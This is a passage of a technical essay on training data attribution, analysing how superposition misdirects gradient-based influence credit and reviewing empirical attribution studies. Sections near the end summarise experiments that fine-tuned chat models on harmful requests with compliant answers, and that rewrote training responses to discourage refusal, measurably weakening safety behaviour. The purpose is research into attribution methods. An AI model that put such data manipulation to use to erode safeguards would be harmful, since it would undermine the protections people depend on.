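Garima and colleagues prove this in an appendix, where they use it to save computation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the direct dot product takes almost 17 million multiplications and the factored one about 8,000. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) also uses dot products between the gradients of training examples and a validation example. It applies the same identity, under the name "ghost dot-product", to avoid storing a separate gradient for every example in a batch.

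We can now write both inputs as sums of features. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ in the training example and $x'_i$ in the query, then

$$h_q \cdot h_z = \sum_i x'_i x_i \lVert W_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} x'_j x_i \, (W_j \cdot W_i)$$

The first sum covers features that are active in both. The second covers pairs of different features, and each pair counts only if the two directions overlap. Cross-feature credit is the part of the score that comes from the second sum:

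$$-\eta\,(\delta_q \cdot \delta_z)\sum_{i \neq j} x'_j x_i \,(W_j \cdot W_i)$$

The overlaps between feature directions are the off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$, the matrix that also determines interference in the toy model. They are all zero when the directions are at right angles to each other.

This definition depends on which features we list, so a claim that superposition misdirected some credit is only as reliable as that list. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while their sum and difference seem to be mixtures of features. Suppose the "cat" and "car" directions have length one and overlap by 0.3. If we list "cat" and "car" as the features, a "cat" example receives cross-feature credit on a "car" query. If we list their sum and difference instead, it receives none, because the sum and difference of two equally long vectors are at right angles.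 The total score is the same either way.

A training example can also look unrelated to the query and still deserve its credit because the two share a feature. Garima and colleagues examined a classifier that correctly labelled an article about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, as being about an office holder. The training examples with the strongest influence against this label included articles about a poet and a pop singer, both labelled "artist". Both articles also describe their subject as a politician, so their credit probably comes from a feature they share with the Azaña article.

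### How the error signals limit cross-feature credit

Overlapping inputs produce a large score only if the error signals overlap too. In a language model's output layer, for example, which has one output per word, the error signal for the loss consists of the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct next word. If the query is the log-probability of its own correct word, its error signal has the same form with the opposite sign.

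Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.2 in both texts. If the correct word is the same in both, $-\delta_q \cdot \delta_z$ is at least 0.64. Now suppose the correct words differ, the model gives each text's correct word a probability of 0.01 in the other text, and the predictions have nothing else in common. The value is then −0.016. An input overlap of 0.3 therefore contributes at least 0.19 to the score in the first case and −0.005 in the second. In the output layer, most of the credit goes to examples with the same next word, whatever their subject. This may be one reason why, as Kowal and colleagues report, influential examples often share words with the query.

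In earlier layers, the overlap of the error signals depends on how later layers use the outputs, so no equally simple rule applies. Two features can overlap heavily in a layer's input and still exchange almost no credit if the model uses them for unrelated purposes.

### A read-out with two overlapping features

To isolate the effect of the inputs, consider a layer with a single output, $y = v \cdot h$. The error signals are then plain numbers, so they cannot be at right angles. We train the weights $v$ with the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(t-y)^2$, where $t$ is the target. The gradient of this loss is $-rh$, where $r = t - y$ is the residual, the amount by which the output falls short of the target. One gradient step on an example therefore changes the output for the query's input by

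$$\eta \, r \, (h_q \cdot h)$$

Suppose two features have unit-length directions with a dot product of 0.3. Training example A contains feature 1 and has a residual of 1, while training example B contains feature 2 and has a residual of 4. The query is the output for an input that contains only feature 1. Ignoring the learning rate, A receives a credit of $1 \times 1 = 1$, and B receives $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$. B therefore ranks above A, even though B does not contain feature 1 and all of its credit is cross-feature credit.

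The output is linear in $v$, so the single-step score is exact here and the Taylor expansion does not cause the misattribution. A real step on B raises the output for feature 1 by more than a real step on A does.

B outranks A because of its large residual. Garima and colleagues saw the same effect in their text classifier, where misclassified training examples had large gradients and appeared as strong influences on many different test examples. They filtered these examples out before looking for patterns. Cosine similarity also removes the effect of the residual. It gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.3, which puts A back above B but still gives B some credit.

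### What the inverse Hessian removes

For this loss, the Hessian is the average of $hh^\top$ over the training set, whatever the targets are. If half of the training examples show each feature, it is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_1 W_1^\top + W_2 W_2^\top\right)$$

The influence function multiplies one of the gradients by $H^{-1}$ before taking the dot product. Let $u = H^{-1}W_2$, so that $Hu = W_2$. Written out, this says

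$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W_1 \cdot u)\,W_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_2 \cdot u)\,W_2 = W_2$$

Since $W_1$ and $W_2$ are linearly independent, this can hold only if $W_1 \cdot u = 0$ and $W_2 \cdot u = 2$. B's credit for the query on feature 1 therefore falls from 1.2 to 0, while A's rises from 1 to 2.

Retraining to convergence gives the same answer. The two feature directions are independent in two dimensions, so $v$ can produce any pair of outputs for the two features. The best output for each feature is the average target of the examples that show it. (A and B can have nonzero residuals at the minimum because other examples of the same features have residuals of the opposite sign.) Removing B therefore changes the best output for feature 2 but not for feature 1.

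B affects the output for feature 1 at first, but the effect later disappears. Suppose we start at the minimum, give one of the two examples a little extra weight, and continue training with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, the output for feature 1 has risen by 0.12 per unit of extra weight on B, compared with 0.10 for A. A's effect overtakes B's on the ninth step. B's effect peaks at about 0.92 around step 20, then falls to 0.11 by step 100 as the other examples of feature 1 pull the output back. A's effect keeps growing towards 2.

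EK-FAC applies the same kind of correction in real networks. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows that preconditioning with K-FAC, the simpler approximation that EK-FAC builds on, preserves the split into two factors. For the inputs, K-FAC uses the same average of $hh^\top$ as the Hessian above.

### How damping brings the credit back

Damping undoes part of this correction. If each feature appears in a fraction $p$ of the examples, the remaining examples do not involve either direction, and the overlap is $c$, then the ratio of cross-feature credit to own-feature credit at equal residuals is

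$$\frac{c\,\lambda}{\lambda + p\,(1-c^2)}$$

The ratio is zero without damping and approaches $c$, its single-step value, as $\lambda$ grows. The table gives the resulting credits for A and B when $p$ is one half.

| Score | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1 | 1.2 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.3 |
| Exact inverse Hessian | 2 | 0 |
| Damping of 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| Damping of 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
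| Damping of 5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

B overtakes A when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.275, which is large compared with this problem's curvatures of 0.65 and 0.35. But the threshold is proportional to $p$, so if each feature appears in one example in a thousand, a damping of 0.0046 is enough. Networks benefit most from superposition when features are rare, so damping restores the most credit where overlap is most likely.

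The direction that separates two overlapping features has less curvature than the direction they share. Activations vary more along $W_1 + W_2$ than along $W_1 - W_2$, and the gap widens as the overlap grows. At an overlap of 0.9, the two curvatures are 0.95 and 0.05. An approximation that is accurate only in high-curvature directions will therefore distinguish the features poorly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) found that low-curvature directions matter for accuracy in general. On two small image datasets, restricting influence functions to high-curvature directions clearly lowered their linear datamodeling scores. The experiment did not measure feature overlap, so it doesn't show that confusion between features caused the drop.

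Stopping training early has an effect much like damping. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) shows that $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ multiply the gradient's component in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by roughly

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

This behaves like $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, but only qualitatively. For 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the damping $\lambda$ is 0.1, which gives B a credit of 0.36, while following the steps themselves gave 0.11.

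The credit that damping leaves with B can still be a correct prediction for a different experiment. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) describes this experiment as retraining from the current parameters, with damping acting as a penalty on moving away from them. Because of that penalty, the other examples of feature 1 can't fully reverse the change in the output.

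### More features than dimensions

Two features in two dimensions can overlap, but they are not in superposition as defined earlier, because the space has room for both at right angles. Three features in the same two dimensions are in superposition. If their directions have unit length and are 120 degrees apart, every pair has a dot product of −0.5. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to study how well a network can read features back.

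If the three features are equally frequent, the average of $hh^\top$ is half the identity matrix, so the inverse Hessian only doubles every score. An example about feature 2 still gets −0.5 times the credit of an example about feature 1 with the same residual. With the earlier residuals of 1 and 4, A's credit goes from 1 to 2 and B's from −2 to −4. Damping doesn't change the ratio either, because $H + \lambda I$ is still a multiple of the identity.

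The ratio can't change because the three directions add up to zero, so the three outputs must too. Raising the output for feature 2 therefore lowers at least one of the others. Retraining shows the same effect when we solve for the best $v$ with and without one example, starting from ten examples of each feature. Removing A lowers the output for feature 1 by 0.071, and removing B raises it by 0.143. The influence function predicts a drop of 0.067 and a rise of 0.133. Here, an example about another feature really does affect the output twice as much as an example about the queried feature, in the opposite direction.

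The same thing happens with any number of features. Let $n$ features of equal frequency share $d$ dimensions, with one active feature per example. The Hessian is $\frac{1}{n}WW^\top$. If the directions span the space, the preconditioned credits at equal residuals form the matrix

$$W^\top H^{-1} W = nP, \qquad P = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W$$

Row $i$ contains the credits for a query on feature $i$. The derivation of the ratio has three steps:

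1. $P$ is an orthogonal projection onto a $d$-dimensional space, so it is symmetric, $P^2 = P$, and its diagonal entries sum to $d$.
2. Entry $i$ on the diagonal of $P^2$ is $\sum_j P_{ij}^2$, which must therefore equal $P_{ii}$. Taking out the term for feature $i$ itself leaves $P_{ii} - P_{ii}^2$ as the sum of the squared cross terms.
3. If the features are evenly spread, so that $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity and all directions have length one, every diagonal entry is $d/n$.

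Dividing the squared cross terms by the squared own term gives

$$\frac{\sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}^2}{P_{ii}^2} = \frac{1 - P_{ii}}{P_{ii}} = \frac{n-d}{d}$$

For the three directions in a plane, the ratio is 1/2, the sum of two squared credits of 1/4. For the pentagon from the toy model, it is 3/2, so the squared cross-feature credits add up to more than the feature's own squared credit. When $n = d$, the ratio is zero.

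The same limit applies to single-step scores. Shi and colleagues report a lower bound on the total squared overlap of $n$ unit-length directions. Dividing it by $n$ gives a minimum average over features of $(n-d)/d$, which evenly spread directions reach. When directions are not evenly spread, the diagonal entries of $P$ differ but still sum to $d$, so the average ratio after preconditioning is also at least $(n-d)/d$. The inverse Hessian can thus compensate for directions that are not at right angles, but it can't remove the overlap that comes from having more features than dimensions.

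The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ is also how much the output for feature $i$ rises if we raise all of that feature's targets by 1 and retrain. For three directions in a plane, that output rises by 2/3 and the other two each fall by 1/3. For evenly spread directions, $P_{ii}$ equals Elhage and colleagues' feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself.

### Which examples receive the credit

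*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies the matrix $WW^\top$, which is $n$ times the Hessian in this derivation. Its example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. The matrix stretches the plane by a factor of 1.5 and the line by a factor of 2. Preconditioning rescales all credit within each group by a constant, so the ratio of cross credit to own credit stays at −0.5 in the first group and −1 in the second. No credit passes between the groups.

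They prove that in toy models whose capacity is fully used, features settle into groups of this kind, with each group spread evenly within its own subspace. If the features in such a model are equally frequent, applying the exact inverse Hessian would leave all of these ratios unchanged. Features in language models may be arranged less neatly, in which case preconditioning has more to correct.

When scores use the inverse Hessian, unequal feature frequencies change which examples receive the credit. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, suppose feature 1 appears in 80% of the examples and features 2 and 3 in 10% each. For a query on feature 2, single-step scores give examples of features 1 and 3 the same ratio of −0.5. Preconditioning with the inverse Hessian changes the ratio to −0.11 for feature 1 and −0.89 for feature 3, so the query is confused less with the common feature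 and more with the other rare one. This happens because the many examples of feature 1 hold its output nearly fixed, so the two rare features effectively share one dimension.

Toy models also suggest where misdirected credit would go. Elhage and colleagues found that features that often occur together tended to have perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tended to have opposite ones. In one model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between sets. If language models do the same, misdirected credit would go mainly to examples on subjects that seldom appear alongside the query's subject, and much of it would be negative. However, when the toy models had too few dimensions to keep co-occurring features perpendicular, they gave them similar directions, which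 would produce positive misdirected credit for examples on the query's own subject.

The size of the effect depends on whether we look at single examples or at many together. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many evenly spread features, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others add up to $(n-d)/d = 9$. That total is divided among more than 40,000 features, so a typical overlap is only about 0.015. An example about a typical other feature would need a residual about 67 times as large as an on-topic example's to receive the same credit. If the overlaps vary like random draws, the largest would be around 0.06, and a residual roughly 16 times as large would be enough.

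Suppose each of the other features supplies one example, with residuals equal in size and random in sign. The cross-feature credit of these examples then typically sums to three times the credit of one on-topic example. Evenly spread superposition could therefore have little effect on the top of a ranking while still changing the predicted effect of removing a large, varied group of examples.

### Whether this credit is an error

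In the read-out with three features in two dimensions, retraining confirms the side effect, so B's score has high counterfactual accuracy but low relevance. A more accurate score would not help a developer find where the model learned about feature 1.

With two features in two dimensions, B's single-step credit of 1.2 is accurate for one more step of training but is an attribution error if a developer plans to delete data and retrain to convergence.

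Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when two layers both hold features in superposition, some of the connections between features are by-products of overlap. They describe these connections as real, because they affect what the model does, but also as noise, because they make the loss worse or at least don't improve it. They trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions from two random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both models, while the by-products in one were unrelated to those in the other. They ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary.

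If overlaps in larger models also differ between training runs, cross-feature credit will too. Retraining from a new random start would then change feature 2's overlaps, so B's effect on feature 1 could disappear or change sign. Over many starts, the effect might average to zero. Repeated fine-tuning of the same pretrained model begins with the same overlaps each time, so the side effect should recur. A score can therefore be accurate for repeated fine-tuning but misleading about how the data would affect a model trained from scratch.

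Some overlap reflects a real relation between features. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, as when a model packs "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" together because they rarely occur together in the data, from structural interference, as when the days of the week share a subspace because their order matters. A user may want to find credit passing from an example about Tuesday to a query about Wednesday, but the formula for cross-feature credit is the same for both kinds of interference.

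Studies of language models have found that training examples can affect apparently unrelated behaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of superposition. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which features of a model's refusal behaviour a single training pair shifts. One pair consisted of a request to write a story about murdering a warthog and a refusal. Its strongest shift towards refusal was, as expected, in a feature for violent or sadistic scenes. The pair also shifted other features, which the paper attributes to updates of shared weights. The paper presents the unexpected shifts as hypotheses for retraining studies to test.

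*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* instead tracked how each example changed each individual weight while a small three-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. One neuron received unusually large updates from examples containing words as different as "song", "war" and "church". Switching it off changed predictions involving 28 words, 18 of which had already been identified from the updates. But a neuron can respond to many features even when their directions are perpendicular, and the post leaves the study of superposed features to future work.

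### When a ReLU hides the effect

Gradient scores capture every side effect of overlap when the read-out is linear, but they can miss one when the output is nonlinear. Suppose the query is now the output after a ReLU, and that its value before the ReLU, the pre-activation, is −0.2. The output is zero and stays at zero after a tiny change in the weights, so the gradient of the query is zero and every training example gets a score of zero.

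Suppose B's own output is switched on, so that B still has a residual of 4. One step on B with a learning rate of 0.25 then raises the query's pre-activation by $0.25 \times 4 \times 0.3 = 0.3$, from −0.2 to 0.1, and its output rises from 0 to 0.1. The gradient score misses this cross-feature effect, and an inverse Hessian doesn't help because it multiplies a gradient of zero. The score can also overstate an effect when a step pushes the pre-activation of an active output below zero. If the pre-activation starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.3, the score predicts that the output will drop by 0.3, but it can drop by only 0.1.

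Smoother activation functions make the first mistake smaller. With GELU, which many language models use in place of ReLU, the slope at −0.2 is about 0.34. The score then predicts a rise of 0.10 for the same step, while the true rise is 0.14.

A ReLU can also prevent cross-feature credit. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each feature has its own output, and an inactive feature's target is zero. With three directions in a plane, an example that shows only feature 2 gives the output for feature 1 a pre-activation of −0.5. The ReLU turns this into zero, which matches the target, so that output produces no error signal. A query on the output for feature 1 has a backward signal only at that output. The example and the query therefore have no backward signal at the same output, and the score is zero even though their inputs have an overlap of −0.5.

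Without the ReLU, the same output would be −0.5, which would give the training example a residual of 0.5 there and restore part of the cross-feature credit. The linear analysis may therefore overstate misdirected credit in a network that has learned to filter out interference between its features. The filter works best when one feature is active at a time. If all three features in the plane are equally active, they cancel, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can then distinguish the input from one with no active features.

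### Where the derivation stops

The derivation keeps the feature directions fixed. In a real network, a training example also changes the earlier layers that produce the activations, so training on B could turn feature 2 away from feature 1 and reduce the overlap. Removing data can also change the whole arrangement of features. In Elhage and colleagues' model with five features in two dimensions, making one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others changed the best solution from a pentagon to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature not represented. A developer who removed most of one feature's examples could cause such a switch, which would change every overlap in the layer at once, and scores that extrapolate from the current parameters can't predict it.

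It also covers only one layer. The gradient dot product for a whole network is the sum of the layers' dot products, and two features can overlap positively in one layer, negatively in the next and hardly at all in a third. The total can be close to zero even when each layer contributes a lot of cross-feature credit, or large even when no single layer stands out.

Language models also activate many features at once. Suppose the training example and the query each activate 20 features at equal strength and have one in common. The dot product of their inputs has one shared term and 399 cross terms. With typical overlaps of 0.015 and random signs, the cross terms add up to about 0.3 of the shared term, which equals the overlap between the two features in the read-out example. With 60 active features on each side, the figure is about 0.9. If features tend to occur together, the signs would be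 less random, and the cross terms could cancel more completely or add up to more.

Texts also contain many tokens, the word-like pieces that a model processes. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum over all the tokens in a text, so the score adds up one product for every pairing of a training token with a query token. A training text of 500 tokens and a query of 100 give 50,000 products, each with its own input overlap and error-signal overlap. The geometry alone doesn't determine how large these overlaps typically are in a trained model or how much they cancel, so both have to be measured.

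## How much misattribution in language models can be traced to superposition?

To estimate how much misattribution comes from superposition, we first need to know how often attribution methods miss the right training examples and what they pick instead. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set up a test in which they largely knew the source of a behaviour in advance. They chose a property of text, split the training corpus into sentences with and without it, and trained two language models from scratch, one on the whole corpus and the other on only the sentences without the property. If the full model answers a question about the property correctly and the filtered model doesn't, the removed sentences probably taught the full model the answer, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

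### Recovering a known property

Four of the properties were grammatical:

- Reflexive pronouns must match the noun they refer to, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".
- Words such as "anymore", known as negative polarity items, need a negation or something similar: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
- Only some quantifiers can follow "there are", so "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not.
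- A question word stays next to its noun, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?" The paper calls this a wh-island effect.

The other property was a fact linking two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For every fact the full model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one of the two if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

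The models followed the GPT-2 design. They had about 125 million parameters when trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and about 356 million when trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The study compared three gradient-based methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, the cosine between gradients with no curvature correction. All three divided out gradient length and left out the output layer and word embeddings. The baseline was BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

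Each grammatical query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The researchers subtracted a training sentence's score on the incorrect sentence from its score on the correct one, which largely cancels whatever the two have in common. They scored five million sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The table gives the results for the largest model as percentages. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

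| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | GradSim hits | TrackStar hits | K-FAC hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-questions | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best of the gradient-based methods on all four patterns, but about half of its top ten lacked the property for polarity items and wh-questions, and about 70% lacked it for reflexives. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, matched K-FAC on wh-questions and did worse than K-FAC on the other two patterns. Its perfect score is less impressive because the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for that pronoun.

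Facts were harder to attribute. TrackStar did best, but at most 35% of its top ten results named both entities in the model trained on mixed text, and 26% in the Wikipedia model. Among facts with enough support in the corpus, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% in the mixed-text model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the Wikipedia model. The filtered Wikipedia model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had got right, but it also got 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw", for example, also removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

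Larger models and training sets didn't make attribution reliably better. For reflexives, K-FAC's precision was clearly higher in the smaller runs, and for the other patterns the differences were modest. If superposition were the only factor, attribution should improve somewhat in a wider model with the same features, but a model trained on more text probably represents more features too. The size comparison therefore can't separate the effect of width from the effect of additional features.

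The exact percentages depend on which questions are included. When Sindlinger and colleagues judged the models by average log-probability per token instead of total log-probability, the set of reflexive questions shrank from 354 to 222 and K-FAC's precision rose from 30.3% to 46.2%. For polarity items, the set shrank from 33 questions to 8 and precision fell to 27.5%. They also trained with a single random seed, and their filter for wh-questions caught only 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample. The broad differences between properties are therefore more trustworthy than gaps of a few points.

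### What ranked highest instead

Most of the highly ranked sentences without the property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has the same verb and a masculine pronoun. For polarity items, some sentences contained only a negation or only a polarity item. A model could plausibly learn part of the pattern from either kind.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues automatically classified the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest in the Wikipedia model. Of these sentences, 19% named both entities in the fact and 66% named just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23" made up 22%, and most of them contained an entity from the correct answer. Across the models and methods, a further 4–9% of sentences stated the same relation about something else, such as another country's capital, and 2–13% contained the wording of the relation but neither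 entity.

About 15% of K-FAC's top ten in the Wikipedia model therefore mentioned neither entity, and some of those still shared the relation. So at most roughly 15% of the top ten had no visible connection to the fact. Cross-feature credit could affect a larger share. For example, a sentence about Warsaw could reach the top ten partly because "Warsaw" is relevant and partly because its other features overlap with those of the query.

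A sentence without the property may still be ranked correctly. The fact filter removed many sentences that named only one entity, while the precision measure counted them as misses. Retraining therefore shows the combined effect of removing these sentences and the others the filter caught, but not which kind the model learned the fact from. Similarly, Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" and retrain, which they would need to do to find out whether such sentences help with reflexives. Their results measure relevance under control, and only a part of what they count as misses can be attribution error.

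### Earlier failures

Earlier tests had also found that gradient scores often pick irrelevant examples. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues reported in 2022 that BM25 beat TracIn at finding the training text behind facts a model learned in fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues later found that BM25 also beat TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found the supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

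Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report misses that are more clearly errors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a chat model with safety training, on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with varying numbers of ordinary instructions. They then used several methods to find the training example with the most influence on a harmful answer. When half of the examples were harmful, a harmful one had the highest plain gradient score 95% of the time. This fell to 29.2% when 25% of the examples were harmful, and to 0.1% when 8% were. The corresponding rates for an influence function with an iterative curvature correction were 95%, 40.8% and 0.3%. Comparing the model's internal representations gave about 97.5% throughout.

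In this experiment, the harmful examples almost certainly caused the harmful behaviour. The attack success rate was 0.48% after fine-tuning on only the ordinary instructions, 90.95% after fine-tuning on only the harmful examples, and 90.48% after fine-tuning on both. Yet for a query about insider trading, the plain gradient score ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Li and colleagues didn't remove that example and retrain to test this ranking, and an answer's loss can depend on ordinary examples even when the attack rate doesn't. But the explanation of linear regression is unlikely to have mattered more than every harmful example.

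The method ranked a harmful example first only 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance, which suggests that something favoured particular ordinary examples. Across its top 20, it did better than chance, with 13.4% harmful examples. One or two ordinary examples with very large gradients could produce this pattern by ranking first for nearly every query. Li and colleagues did not report testing this. They attribute the poor results to errors in the inverse Hessian, incomplete convergence and the loose connection between parameter changes and behaviour.

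How badly the methods failed depended on the task. When Li and colleagues asked them to match simple arithmetic problems to training problems of the same type, all of them chose the right type at least 98% of the time on Llama 2. On sentence transformations, the plain gradient score was right only 14% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. An explanation based on superposition would have to account for why the features for arithmetic problems overlap so much less than those for sentence transformations. Li and colleagues did not measure these features.

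### Influential examples that matter when rewritten

The tests so far check whether highly ranked examples look right. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer acts on the ranking. They fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters and studied abstention, meaning whether a model declines a question that has no reliable answer. The query was the average log-probability of a suitable response to 300 such questions. They scored the training examples with EK-FAC and selected the top 2.5%, which they call supposedly helpful, and the bottom 2.5%, which they call supposedly harmful.

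They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after making one of four changes to the selected examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, replacing their responses with abstentions, or replacing their responses with attempts to answer. The influence function directly predicts only the effects of deletion and extra weight. Changing the response changes the example's gradient, so the original score does not predict the result.

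Deleting the chosen examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting them worked much better. Replacing their responses with abstentions made the models abstain more, replacing them with answers made the models abstain less, and both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. For the smallest model, Luo and colleagues also chose examples by gradient length, loss, TRAK, a probe and uncorrected gradient similarity, but the examples chosen with EK-FAC had the largest lasting effects.

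They repeated the experiment on the refusal of harmful requests with OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behaviour. The unmodified fine-tuned model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Supposedly helpful | Supposedly harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
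| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the supposedly harmful examples should have raised the score, but it lowered the score as much as deleting the helpful ones did. Doubling the examples' weight had the opposite of the predicted effect in both groups. Rewriting responses to discourage refusal had a large effect even on randomly chosen examples, so part of the success of rewriting comes from the new responses rather than from how the examples were selected. On two other safety tests in the same experiment, rewriting random examples was about as damaging as rewriting the influential ones, or more so.

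This seems to conflict with the career-advice experiment, in which removing the fifth of the data with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced misalignment by about five points. Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5%. If the effect were proportional to the amount removed, we would expect a change of about 0.6 points, which would be easy to miss with only a few training runs. But the small amount removed can't be the whole explanation, because they also varied the weight on the selected examples and still found no consistent trend.

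Luo and colleagues trained a probe for unanswerable questions on separate data and found that examples from both ends of the influence ranking scored well above the training set's average. One supposedly helpful example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* with a refusal. A supposedly harmful one paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar with an answer given despite doubtful information. EK-FAC therefore tended to find examples on the right subject but failed to predict the effect of training on them more or less.

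The probe result makes superposition less likely to be the main cause of these failed predictions. If it were, we might expect the ends of the ranking to contain many unrelated examples whose features overlap with unanswerability, but the probe showed the opposite tendency. The result doesn't rule superposition out, because the probe measured an average and its direction could itself overlap with other features.

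### What rival explanations predict

Several other causes could produce the same mistakes as superposition. Each should make different irrelevant examples rank highly, and different changes should lower their rank.

| Cause | Irrelevant examples that should rank highly | What should lower their rank |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Texts that use the query's words in another sense or context | Rewording the training texts |
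| Co-occurring properties | Texts with a property that often accompanies the one of interest | Comparing queries that differ only in the property of interest |
| Gradient length | The same few texts for many unrelated queries | Dividing by gradient length |
| Poor curvature estimates | Texts that resemble the query in ways common across the data | A more accurate inverse Hessian |
| Superposition | Texts whose features overlap with the query's, even without a visible link | Making the feature directions less similar |

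Shared wording affects which examples K-FAC retrieves. When it correctly retrieved a reflexive sentence in the largest model, the sentence contained the same pronoun as the query 96.3% of the time. The corresponding figures were 98.7% for wh-questions, 88.5% for quantifiers and 79.0% for polarity items. We saw earlier that the output layer favours examples with the same next word. Sindlinger and colleagues left that layer out, so the preference for shared wording must also arise elsewhere in the network.

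However, word matching can't explain all the mistakes. A method that only looked for "himself" would have recovered reflexives as well as BM25 did, but 70% of K-FAC's top ten sentences lacked a reflexive. Those sentences often matched the query in gender, verb or sentence structure, which is evidence that co-occurring properties cause some of the mistakes. The benefit of using pairs of sentences is further evidence. For reflexives and polarity items, K-FAC's precision was much lower when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their scores on the correct sentence alone, because those scores also reflect everything the two sentences in a pair have in common.

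Even here, co-occurrence and superposition are difficult to tell apart, because what counts as cross-feature credit depends on which features we list. Credit for "his knee" comes from a shared feature if we list masculine gender, but is cross-feature credit if we list only "his" and "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues describe what the sentences contain, so we can't tell from their description which list matches the model's features.

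Gradient length is the best explanation for the strange 0.1% result on Llama 2, but it can't explain the misses in *Under the Influence*, because every method there used cosine similarity, which removes length. Removing gradient length can also favor short sentences, which have few other words to dilute the effect of one relevant name. Sindlinger and colleagues explain fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23" this way. Gradient length also doesn't explain why influential examples responded well to rewriting, since choosing examples by gradient length alone produced much weaker effects.

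Correcting for curvature helped with grammar, where K-FAC beat GradSim on every pattern. But TrackStar did worse than GradSim on wh-questions. On a smaller sample of 500,000 sentences per pattern, replacing K-FAC with EK-FAC, a more refined approximation, raised average precision only from 55.9% to 56.1%. Both approximations treat layers separately, so this comparison doesn't show how an exact inverse Hessian would perform.

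The same comparison gives an indirect test of superposition. Damping restores cross-feature credit that the inverse Hessian would otherwise remove, so if that credit were pushing relevant sentences out of the top ten, less damping should help. When Sindlinger and colleagues lowered damping from 10% to 1% of the average curvature, average precision fell by about one point, from 55.9% to 55.0% for K-FAC and from 56.1% to 55.4% for EK-FAC. This is slight evidence against removable overlap as a major cause, but it doesn't rule it out, because the curvature that separates two rare features may be well below 1% of the average, and estimates of such low curvature are noisy.

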